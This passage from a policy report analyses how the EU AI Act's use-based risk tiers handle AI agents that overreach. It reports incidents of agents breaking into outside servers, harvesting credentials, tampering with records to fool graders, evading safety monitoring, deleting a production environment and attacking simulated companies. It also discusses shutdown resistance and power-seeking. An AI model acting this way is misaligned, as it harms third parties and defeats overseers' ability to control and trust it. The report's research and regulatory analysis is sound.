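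OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for similar behaviour. Out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research prototype. In the July test, agents were more likely to join the improvised message board when they had a harder task or did more reasoning. These findings fit the modest explanation, but a trend within one run does not isolate the effect of the rewards from other changes during training.

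Anthropic tested the cause more directly by training a model on 80 of its real training environments that were vulnerable to cheating, then putting the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

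That comparison is good evidence that rewarded cheating can cause serious overreach. It does not show how much such cheating contributes to overreach in ordinary models, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of its incidents. But flaws in training environments are common enough to matter. When the company froze its production training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

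Training of this kind could leave an agent with a habit or with something more like a goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes one such habit. GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use. The post interprets the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, as the work of a system that had acquired the goal of succeeding at tasks. It compares the attack to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips.

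If Astral Codex Ten is right about the goal, the modest explanation is a case of instrumental reasoning, because the agent seeks access in order to finish its task. Under the stronger thesis, agents will also seek much more power than their present task requires, and will keep it even when humans resist.

### Which account fits the 2026 cases?

Experts' disagreement about whether OpenAI's agents went "rogue" is partly about what the word means. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says they did not, because they did what they had been asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts the word in the sense that their behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that they had developed malicious goals. Like Woodward, he starts his explanation with the task the agents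 were given.

Most of the evidence suggests that agents overreach to score well on their tasks rather than to gain power for general purposes. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no model has ever solved. An agent that wanted power for general purposes would have had reason to seek it during easy tasks as well. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their records to fool the automatic graders, but it found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. This fits an agent that wants a high score, because the grader determines the score. An agent that hoped to keep its power would have more reason to mislead people, who are a greater threat to it than a grader is.

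Some details fit less neatly. The agent that found the 14 credentials posted them for other agents, which did not obviously help with its own task. Another agent created a lasting account on OpenAI's package service, using administrator rights that a different agent had obtained by a trick. OpenAI believes the sharing began as a carry-over from training in which agents had an official tool for working together, and a lasting account is useful for a long task. These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI arrived at them after the fact.

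Better evidence would come from situations where the two accounts predict different behaviour:

| Test | An agent that only wants to finish its task | An agent that seeks power more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a password that is useless for the task | Ignores it | Collects it |
| Assign only tasks that it can solve as intended | Rarely overreaches | Keeps overreaching |
| Announce a shutdown for after the task is finished | Accepts it | Resists or tries to copy itself |
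| Stop rewarding unauthorised routes in training | Overreaches less everywhere | Overreaches less only where it expects monitoring |

Astral Codex Ten asks whether the model would have resisted being switched off if that had kept it from getting a good score. Resistance would be worrying, but it would not settle whether power-seeking explains overreach, since even an agent that cared only about its score would have a reason to resist. A shutdown after the work is finished would be a better test, because resisting it would no longer help the score.

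The evidence on the last test is mixed. After training that penalised unauthorised actions, GPT-6 Astra avoided planted shortcuts but still attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations. It may have learned to avoid only what monitors catch, or the training may simply not have generalised far enough. For now, the modest explanation accounts for more of the agents' behaviour and requires fewer assumptions about their goals.

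### What regulators need to assume

A use-based tier can fail on much weaker premises than Carlsmith's. Even if no agent wants power for its own sake, the tier can fail because access outside the assigned scope is sometimes useful for ordinary tasks and agents sometimes take it. The time-stamp case shows both, as do the replayed coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra used a secret key that nobody had offered it. Thorstad argues that the policy interest in existential risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument, and that the power-seeking literature has not supplied one. A regulator could accept this and still conclude that an agent's stated purpose does not reliably predict what it will do.

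Overreach challenges risk tiers in a way that ordinary product failures don't challenge product-safety law. Brake failure is a hazard of driving, and the manufacturer assessed the car for driving, but when a meeting-summary agent ranks job applicants, the harm comes from a use that nobody assessed. Frequency still matters. If agents overreached once in a decade, regulators could deal with each case as it came, but developers have measured far higher rates.

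Which of the two accounts is right matters more for remedies. If the modest explanation is right, developers can do a lot to reduce overreach by repairing flawed training environments, checking that tasks are solvable and rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck. Customers can help by stating clearly what is off limits. Tests before release would also be fairly informative if they resembled real work.

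If the stronger thesis were true, all of these would be less reliable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers who penalise the power-seeking they observe may inadvertently reward agents for seeking power discreetly. A clean test result would be weak evidence of safety, because an agent with plans of its own would have reason to behave well while people were watching. Regulators would have to rely on controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as monitoring and off switches that it cannot reach. They might also need to limit the capability of deployed models, even for harmless uses.

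The two sets of remedies overlap, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task can also learn to hide things. Anthropic's deliberately flawed model tried to evade monitoring only so that it could cheat. Regulators therefore have reason to require monitoring that an agent cannot alter, whether agents overreach to gain power or just to finish their tasks. A capability limit that applies to every use would be much harder to justify in the second case.

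## Can the law reclassify a system that changed its own scope?

The AI Act has several provisions for correcting a classification that no longer fits. Reclassifying the office agent would depend on them, because its provider described it truthfully and its low tier was right when it went on sale.

The table shows what triggers each provision. It follows the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

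| Provision | What sets it in motion | Systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Change of purpose, Article 25(1)(c) | A deployer or other third party turns a system to a listed use | Systems outside the high-risk tier |
| Substantial modification, Articles 3(23) and 25(1)(b) | An unforeseen change affects compliance or the assessed purpose | High-risk systems |
| Post-market monitoring, Article 72 | The provider collects data on the system in use | High-risk systems |
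| Incident reports, Article 73 | The provider or deployer learns of a serious incident | High-risk systems |
| Systems presenting a risk, Article 79 | An authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk | Any AI system, on its opening words |
| Wrongly exempted systems, Article 80 | An authority doubts the provider's use of an exemption | Systems with a listed purpose |
| Revision of the list, Articles 7 and 112 | The European Commission reviews the list each year | Whole categories of use |

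Nearly all of these begin when a person or an authority notices something or makes a decision. The exception is the definition of substantial modification, which does not specify who or what must cause the change.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25(1)(c) passes the provider's duties to a customer who starts using a system for a high-risk purpose. This works well when personnel managers decide to use the office agent's interview summaries to score job applicants.

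Suppose instead that the agent starts adding a ranking of staff to its summaries, unprompted, and a manager starts consulting the ranking before promotions. The agent cannot take on the provider's duties, because the Act defines a provider as a person, company, authority or other body. Nobody at the company set out to change the system's purpose, but a court could reasonably hold that the manager changed it by relying on the ranking. It is unclear how much reliance that would take. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should give examples.

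If the manager's reliance is enough, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without knowing it, and has to document software that another company built. Article 25(2) helps somewhat, because the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus spelled out that this cooperation includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

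However, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers have a strong reason to specify this, because consistently excluding high-risk uses keeps their product in a low tier. The exclusion would leave the employer with a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. In practice the employer would have to stop using the ranking, which may be what the legislators wanted. But the employer will stop only if someone realises that a few extra lines in a meeting summary have legal consequences.

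### Substantial modification and three kinds of change

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose the provider assessed. The definition does not require a "deliberate change", as Colorado's law does, so a change that an agent made by itself could qualify.

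The definition of substantial modification relies on comparing a change with a conformity assessment, though, and only high-risk systems have one. If a recruitment tool began to evaluate existing employees, its provider could compare this new use with the purpose it had assessed. The office agent's provider never carried out such an assessment, so it has nothing to compare a change with. The rule can therefore require reassessment of a high-risk system, but it cannot move an agent up from a lower tier.

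Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent can change, each with its own legal consequence.

*Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing tools from a documented list, retrieving documents, and using information from earlier in the same session. For example, a recruitment tool might check a calendar before proposing an interview. Such adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.

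*Continued learning* means the system's internals change after release, for example when the provider keeps training the model on recruiters' choices. Such a change may be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it.

*Emergent drift* is the hardest to classify. An agent may find uses for its tools that nobody anticipated, build up a memory that gradually changes its behavior, combine tools to go beyond its documented uses, or find ways around oversight. For example, the recruitment tool might save a note that one recruiter likes detailed profiles, then begin searching applicants' social media accounts.

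A provider might try to make every change count as "anticipated" by writing that the agent may use any connected tool in any order. The Act limits this somewhat, because Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe planned changes in detail, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Such a broad permission is unlikely to meet that standard.

Older product law does not settle whether a system that changed its own scope counts as a new product. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, treats changed software as a new product if three conditions hold: the change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard is different or the risk is greater; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Whoever modified the product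 then becomes its manufacturer. This approach works for a firmware update, but an agent's drift may have no clear date or author, and nobody supplies the agent again afterwards. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules.

### Is it lawful to sell an agent whose drift nobody can trace?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They argue that a provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. They recommend that the provider regularly snapshot the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the behaviour it originally assessed, and set thresholds that trigger a reassessment.

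They describe this as the current legal position, but the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. When they wrote, in April 2026, the requirements were due to apply from August. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, and until then the Act does not bar such an agent.

Some of these agents may also stay on sale afterwards, because the requirements do not apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model once one unit has been lawfully released. Because drift changes what an agent does without anyone changing its design, a provider could release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep selling it, however much the agents already in use have drifted. Replacing the underlying model would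 probably count as a significant design change, though the text does not address that case. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The conclusion is more convincing for high-risk agents that first go on sale after the cut-off date. Article 72 requires providers to collect data to evaluate whether the system *continues* to comply, and a provider that cannot detect drift cannot do that. The provider could reply that the Act tolerates some remaining risk, and that Article 9 covers only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This is a fair defence for drift the provider can detect but not fully prevent, but a much weaker one for drift it cannot detect, because it then has no basis for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

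Traceability is also a matter of degree. Suppose the recruitment agent searched outside an applicant's file in 1% of tasks during its assessment. In 1,000 logged tasks, the provider would expect about 10 such searches, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 25 would be a clear warning. A rise from 1% to 1.2% would be much harder to spot, because the difference would reach two standard deviations only after about 10,000 tasks. The provider could detect either change this way only if it had thought to count those searches. A way of using tools that nobody anticipated might not appear in any of its statistics.

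Nannini and colleagues report that validated methods for measuring drift hardly exist for systems of several cooperating agents. If authorities applied the conclusion strictly, few such systems could be sold for high-risk uses. Authorities will more likely accept reasonable monitoring and argue about what counts as reasonable.

### No duty to monitor the lower tiers

The monitoring this argument relies on is compulsory only for systems already classified as high-risk. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyse data throughout a system's life, including data on its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Deployers must also monitor these systems, keep their logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a risk.

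None of this applies to the office agent. Its provider doesn't have to check whether it has begun to rank people, and the customer doesn't have to keep the logs that would show when the ranking began. The Act requires monitoring only after classification, but without monitoring the office agent, no one would discover that its classification no longer fits. A careful provider might monitor anyway, for security or to improve the product, but what it learned could move the product into a tier with higher compliance costs, so the Act gives the provider a slight reason not to monitor.

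Incident reporting has the same limit. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights also count as serious incidents. A discriminatory staff ranking could well be such a breach, but the office agent's provider would not have to report it.

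In December 2025, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Writing and deploying code is not a listed high-risk use, so the reporting duty would not normally cover an agent like Kiro. Even for a high-risk system, a 13-hour outage might not count as a disruption of infrastructure, which must be both serious and irreversible, though it might still count as serious harm to property.

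The deadlines also start on the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own cases, so under a 15-day rule it could have reported that case more than seven months after the event and still met the deadline.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they do not yet bind anyone because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Digital Omnibus also dropped the requirement that the Commission adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission now has until September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

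### Staff rankings and administrator credentials

Suppose that, in the same month, the office agent begins to rank staff based on their personnel files and also finds and uses a system administrator's credentials.

The ranking closely resembles a listed use. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The agent would be high-risk if the provider had sold it for this purpose. But the provider's documents still describe it as a tool for summarising meetings, and on the Commission's reading those documents determine whether it is high-risk.

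Article 80 lets an authority reclassify a system that the provider wrongly treated as not high-risk, but only where the provider relied on the exemption in Article 6(3). The office agent's provider never needed that exemption, so reclassification would depend on Article 25, and on whether the manager relied on the ranking. If managers ignore the ranking, the agent may go on ranking staff indefinitely without changing tier.

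The credentials match no use listed in Annex III. Seven of its eight areas, such as education and migration, do not concern access to computer systems. The eighth, critical infrastructure, covers only systems *intended* as safety components, for example in the supply of water or electricity. Even if the office agent worked at a water company and the credentials gave it control of the pumps, it would not fit this entry, because nobody intended it to keep the water supply safe.

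A list of uses is poorly suited to administrator credentials, which are a means to many uses. With them, the agent could read every personnel file, alter salaries or delete its own logs. Some of these uses are close to listed ones, but the Act does not raise an agent's tier merely because the agent could now do them.

The European Commission could try to add such cases to the list under Article 7, which allows it to add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already listed. In judging that risk, it must consider how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them, and what harm they have reportedly already caused. The incidents of 2026 would be relevant evidence. But a new entry must fall within one of the eight existing areas and describe systems that someone intends to use there. Adding a new area would take legislation, and the Commission's first report on whether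 the Act needs one is due by August 2028. Legislators postponed Article 7, among other provisions, to December 2027. A new entry would also cover a category of products, so the Commission could not use it to reclassify one company's agent.

Other laws would still apply to both events. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, which confirmed that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides the purpose of its data processing remains legally responsible, however autonomously the agent acts. The employer would therefore be responsible under data protection law for the agent's reading of personnel files. This helps the staff concerned, but it does not move the agent to a new risk tier or require anyone to test it for bias.

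### Agents that nobody has released

Most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to run dangerous tests to find out what their models can do, and a conformity assessment of an unfinished system would mean little. But the exclusion assumes that an unreleased system stays in the laboratory, which was untrue of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

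Article 2(8) would almost certainly exclude the testing of OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release. It would exclude the testing of Anthropic's internal research model for the same reason. The exclusion covers only tests before release, so it is less clear whether the article excludes the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, but a test probably does not fall into that category just because the agent reaches the real internet. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI believed that their agents were confined, and no provider's intended purpose for a system is to break into a stranger's servers. An authority can suspend real-world testing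 under the Act after a serious incident, a power that would have been useful in July.

In-house use is different, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU for its intended purpose. OpenAI's pre-release model was in internal use when it posted to GitHub. If OpenAI's staff in the EU had used it for ordinary work, the exclusion would probably have ended, even though no customer could buy the model. But this would have made little difference to its tier, since general research and coding are not listed uses. The model's intended purpose would also have been hard to establish, because companies rarely write instructions or sales material for tools they do not sell.

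A developer can therefore use a very capable agent throughout its own business without any high-risk duties, provided the developer avoids listed uses such as recruitment. It may still have separate duties that apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 2(8), testing must comply with other EU law, so laws on data protection or computer crime can still apply to the agents' break-ins at other companies. Those laws deal with a break-in after it happens, whereas a risk tier is supposed to require precautions beforehand.

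### The power to act against any risky system

Defenders of the Act can answer much of this with Article 79, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. When a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system, whatever its tier. Anyone can lodge a complaint, including an employee who lost a promotion because of the office agent's ranking, and the authority must take it into account. The procedure starts from the risk rather than the provider's description, which seems to be what an agent with a growing scope requires.

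The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, and Article 79 lets it order corrections, withdrawal or recall only if it finds a breach. But the office agent has few duties to breach. Article 82 covers systems that are dangerous even though they comply, but only high-risk ones. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) also suggests a narrow reading, since it states that the procedure should apply to systems that present a risk and are also high-risk, prohibited or in breach of the transparency rules.

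An authority might get around this by finding that the employer became a provider when its managers relied on the ranking. From December 2027, it could then order the employer to meet the high-risk requirements or stop. This would not work for the credentials, which match no listed use. The authority could also try the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which Article 74 extends to every AI system the Act covers. The provider could reasonably reply that legislators wrote a specific rule for systems that are compliant but dangerous, and limited it to the high-risk tier.

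According to Nannini and colleagues, other product laws do not fill the gap either. They think the EU's general product safety regulation probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of that software, but it requires products to be secure against attack and does not require agents to be harmless to people in normal operation.

If the authority finds a breach, the procedure is fairly quick on paper. The authority can give the company at most 15 working days to correct the problem. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country. Other member states then have three months to object, and if one does, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the measure was justified. These later steps do not delay the national measure. However, the evaluation has no deadline, and there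 is no limit on how long it may take for someone to complain.

When one company develops both the agent and its underlying model, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, usually takes over enforcement. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to reply whether it will. The office can also act on its own initiative or on a complaint, so enforcement doesn't have to wait four months. Still, Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention.

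A three-week delay would be acceptable for the ranking because promotions happen only a few times a year. The agent would also repeat the behaviour at other customers, and a correction by the provider could protect all of them. Car makers recall faulty models in a similar way. But first someone has to notice the ranking, and the authority has to find a breach.

Speed matters much more for the credentials. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about three days, and as Gardhouse and Oueslati point out, some of an agent's actions on outside systems are impossible to undo. If an authority ordered a correction within 15 working days, it would come too late for an incident that short and could only help prevent the next one. The company's own administrator could revoke the credentials within minutes of noticing that the agent had them.

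## Where do existing rules already assess capability?

The EU AI Act has tiers based on use and a second track based on what a model can do. The second track places duties on the company that provides the underlying model, regardless of what other companies build with it. Several AI developers have set their own capability thresholds, and California and New York have passed laws aimed at the largest developers and models.

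### When does a model carry systemic risk?

The Act classifies a model as a *general-purpose model with systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text that includes the July 2026 amendments, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

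Engineers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and about 1.02 × 10²⁵ on 17 trillion, just over it. The two models would probably behave much alike, which is a good reason for the threshold to be only a presumption.

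The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can access, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

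Autonomy and tool use can be "decisive" in a designation, according to the European Commission's page on agents. But Annex XIII doesn't set pass marks or weights, so a provider can't work out in advance how much autonomy would lead to designation. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes a more systematic method, which would statistically reduce scores from a varied set of benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability and use those to identify high-impact models.

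### What the model's provider has to do

Under *Article 55*, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers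 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Most of the detail is in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The Code's safety rules, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a signatory to complete a full risk assessment and give the AI Office a report on the model before release. The signatory must normally also use independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

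Signatories' deadlines for reporting incidents fit the events of 2026 better than the deadlines for high-risk systems do. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The high-risk rules have no such category. The five days still begin only when the signatory learns of its model's involvement. But signatories also promise to look for incidents, for example in media reports, police reports and incident databases, so a signatory that never looks would break its commitment.

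This track also starts earlier than the tiers do. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release, and signatories promise to run lighter tests throughout development. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so OpenAI's research prototype may have been outside these rules too. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol is more clearly in scope because OpenAI sells it.

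### Loss of control and tests with tools

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The European Commission's chapter defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

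The office agent's payroll login falls far short of this, since an administrator could revoke the password and switch the agent off. It probably wouldn't be a systemic risk either, because the Act reserves that term for risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A model that behaved the same way in thousands of companies' agents would be more likely to qualify. The chapter's list of risk sources also includes several that matter for ordinary overreach, such as access to tools, the ability to evade oversight, collusion with other AI systems, and a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the law.

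A signatory has to test its model with tools and supporting software like those the model will have in use. It must consider the integrations it plans, as well as any it knows people already use with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own. A provider that knows many customers connect models to mail and shared files would have to test its model with a mailbox and a file store. It could plant a password there and see what the model did, but it would still not know about the forgotten note at one particular customer.

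A signatory must also update its report when the model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, and the chapter gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a possible cause. New integrations, serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update. The provider must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change. These requirements suit agents much better than the rule on substantial modification, which covers only high-risk systems.

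### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The Code has each signatory define its own risk tiers rather than fixing the capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may proceed only if it is.

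Developers wrote policies of this kind before the Code existed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical", for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. A model with tools would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", some of which concern a model's ability to undermine human control.

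Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a series of AI Safety Levels that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold a model back if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

These thresholds are high because they concern catastrophes. A model that regularly used old passwords to check payroll figures could remain below all of them. OpenAI's 2025 version did name long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, but it set no thresholds for them that would trigger safeguards.

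### Size thresholds in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from their internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

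New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither state requires a model to pass a test, but federal proposals in late 2026 would require tests before release or further training. One example of how this could work is an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

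| Rules | Trigger | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Developers' frameworks | Capability levels that the developer chooses | Safeguards before release or during development | Company policy, which developers can rewrite |
| California's act | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and incident reports | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
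| New York's RAISE Act | Similar size thresholds | Published safety plans and incident reports | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal proposals | Advanced models, however each proposal defines them | Testing before release or further training | Proposals only |

### Do these triggers pick out the right models?

Training compute is a crude measure of capability. OpenAI's research prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol but did far more damage. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were both almost certainly trained with well over 10²⁵ FLOP, but Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network and Astra succeeded on every attempt. Training compute also doesn't account for the tools a model has or how much reasoning it does in use.

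The best defense of a compute threshold is that it only has to identify the models worth testing. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, and the later evaluation can measure capability directly. But the EU's threshold is becoming a less selective filter. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon exceed the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10²⁵ in the official text in July 2026.

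Small developers pose the opposite problem, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks as a second trigger and reserving expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are heading for high-risk uses. Such benchmarks are still immature, and many cover only a narrow kind of behaviour.

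The Commission could designate a small developer's model under Annex XIII, but it would first have to learn that the model was dangerous. California and New York are less able to do this, because the main duties in their laws depend on the developer's size. That choice is understandable, since a start-up with ten employees could hardly run 30,000 tests or pay several outside evaluators.

The EU places the extra duties on the model's provider, not on every product that uses the model, so the company that sells the meeting tool has none of them. This weakens another objection, that capability without context overstates risk because a very capable model does little harm if all it can do is write summaries in a locked-down account. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some risks are easier to reduce in the model than in each product. If a model tends to reproduce sensitive training data, for example,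 one repair by its provider is more reliable than a separate filter in every agent.

Letting companies set their own thresholds is harder to defend. A developer under commercial pressure can raise a threshold or rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did. In the EU, signatories at least have to justify their tiers and show the AI Office their unredacted framework and model report. The Commission can then run its own evaluation, but its capacity to do so is limited. A few days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. Letting companies set thresholds is easier to defend while nobody knows what the right ones are, but only if someone outside the company has time to check them.

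### Who knows what about the office agent?

Even a well-tested model can be used in a setting its provider never considered. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between the model's provider, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer. Some risks appear only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace, so the model's provider cannot fully manage them before release.

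Suppose that one company provides the model, another builds the office agent on it, and a third uses the agent.

| Who | The model's test results | The agent's tools | The password in the shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Has them all | Knows the common integrations | Doesn't know |
| Agent's provider | Has what the model provider publishes or shares | Knows the tools it built in | Doesn't know |
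| Customer | Has what is public | Knows what its administrator connected | Could find out, but has forgotten |
| AI Office | Has the model report | Knows what the model report covers | Doesn't know |

The Act requires providers to share some of this information. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the model's provider must record its evaluation results in a technical file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. It must also give the agent's provider separate documentation that allows "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires this documentation to cover the model's intended tasks, the rules for acceptable use, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. Article 53 does not expressly entitle the agent's provider to the evaluation results.

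The agent's provider can ask the model's provider for more information. Under the transparency chapter of the AI Office's Code, signatories should normally answer within 14 days if the information is necessary for integrating the model and complying with the Act. The agent's provider could sensibly ask how often the model uses passwords that it comes across. The model's provider might never have tested this, or it might reply that the answer is a trade secret or that the provider of a meeting tool has too few duties to need it.

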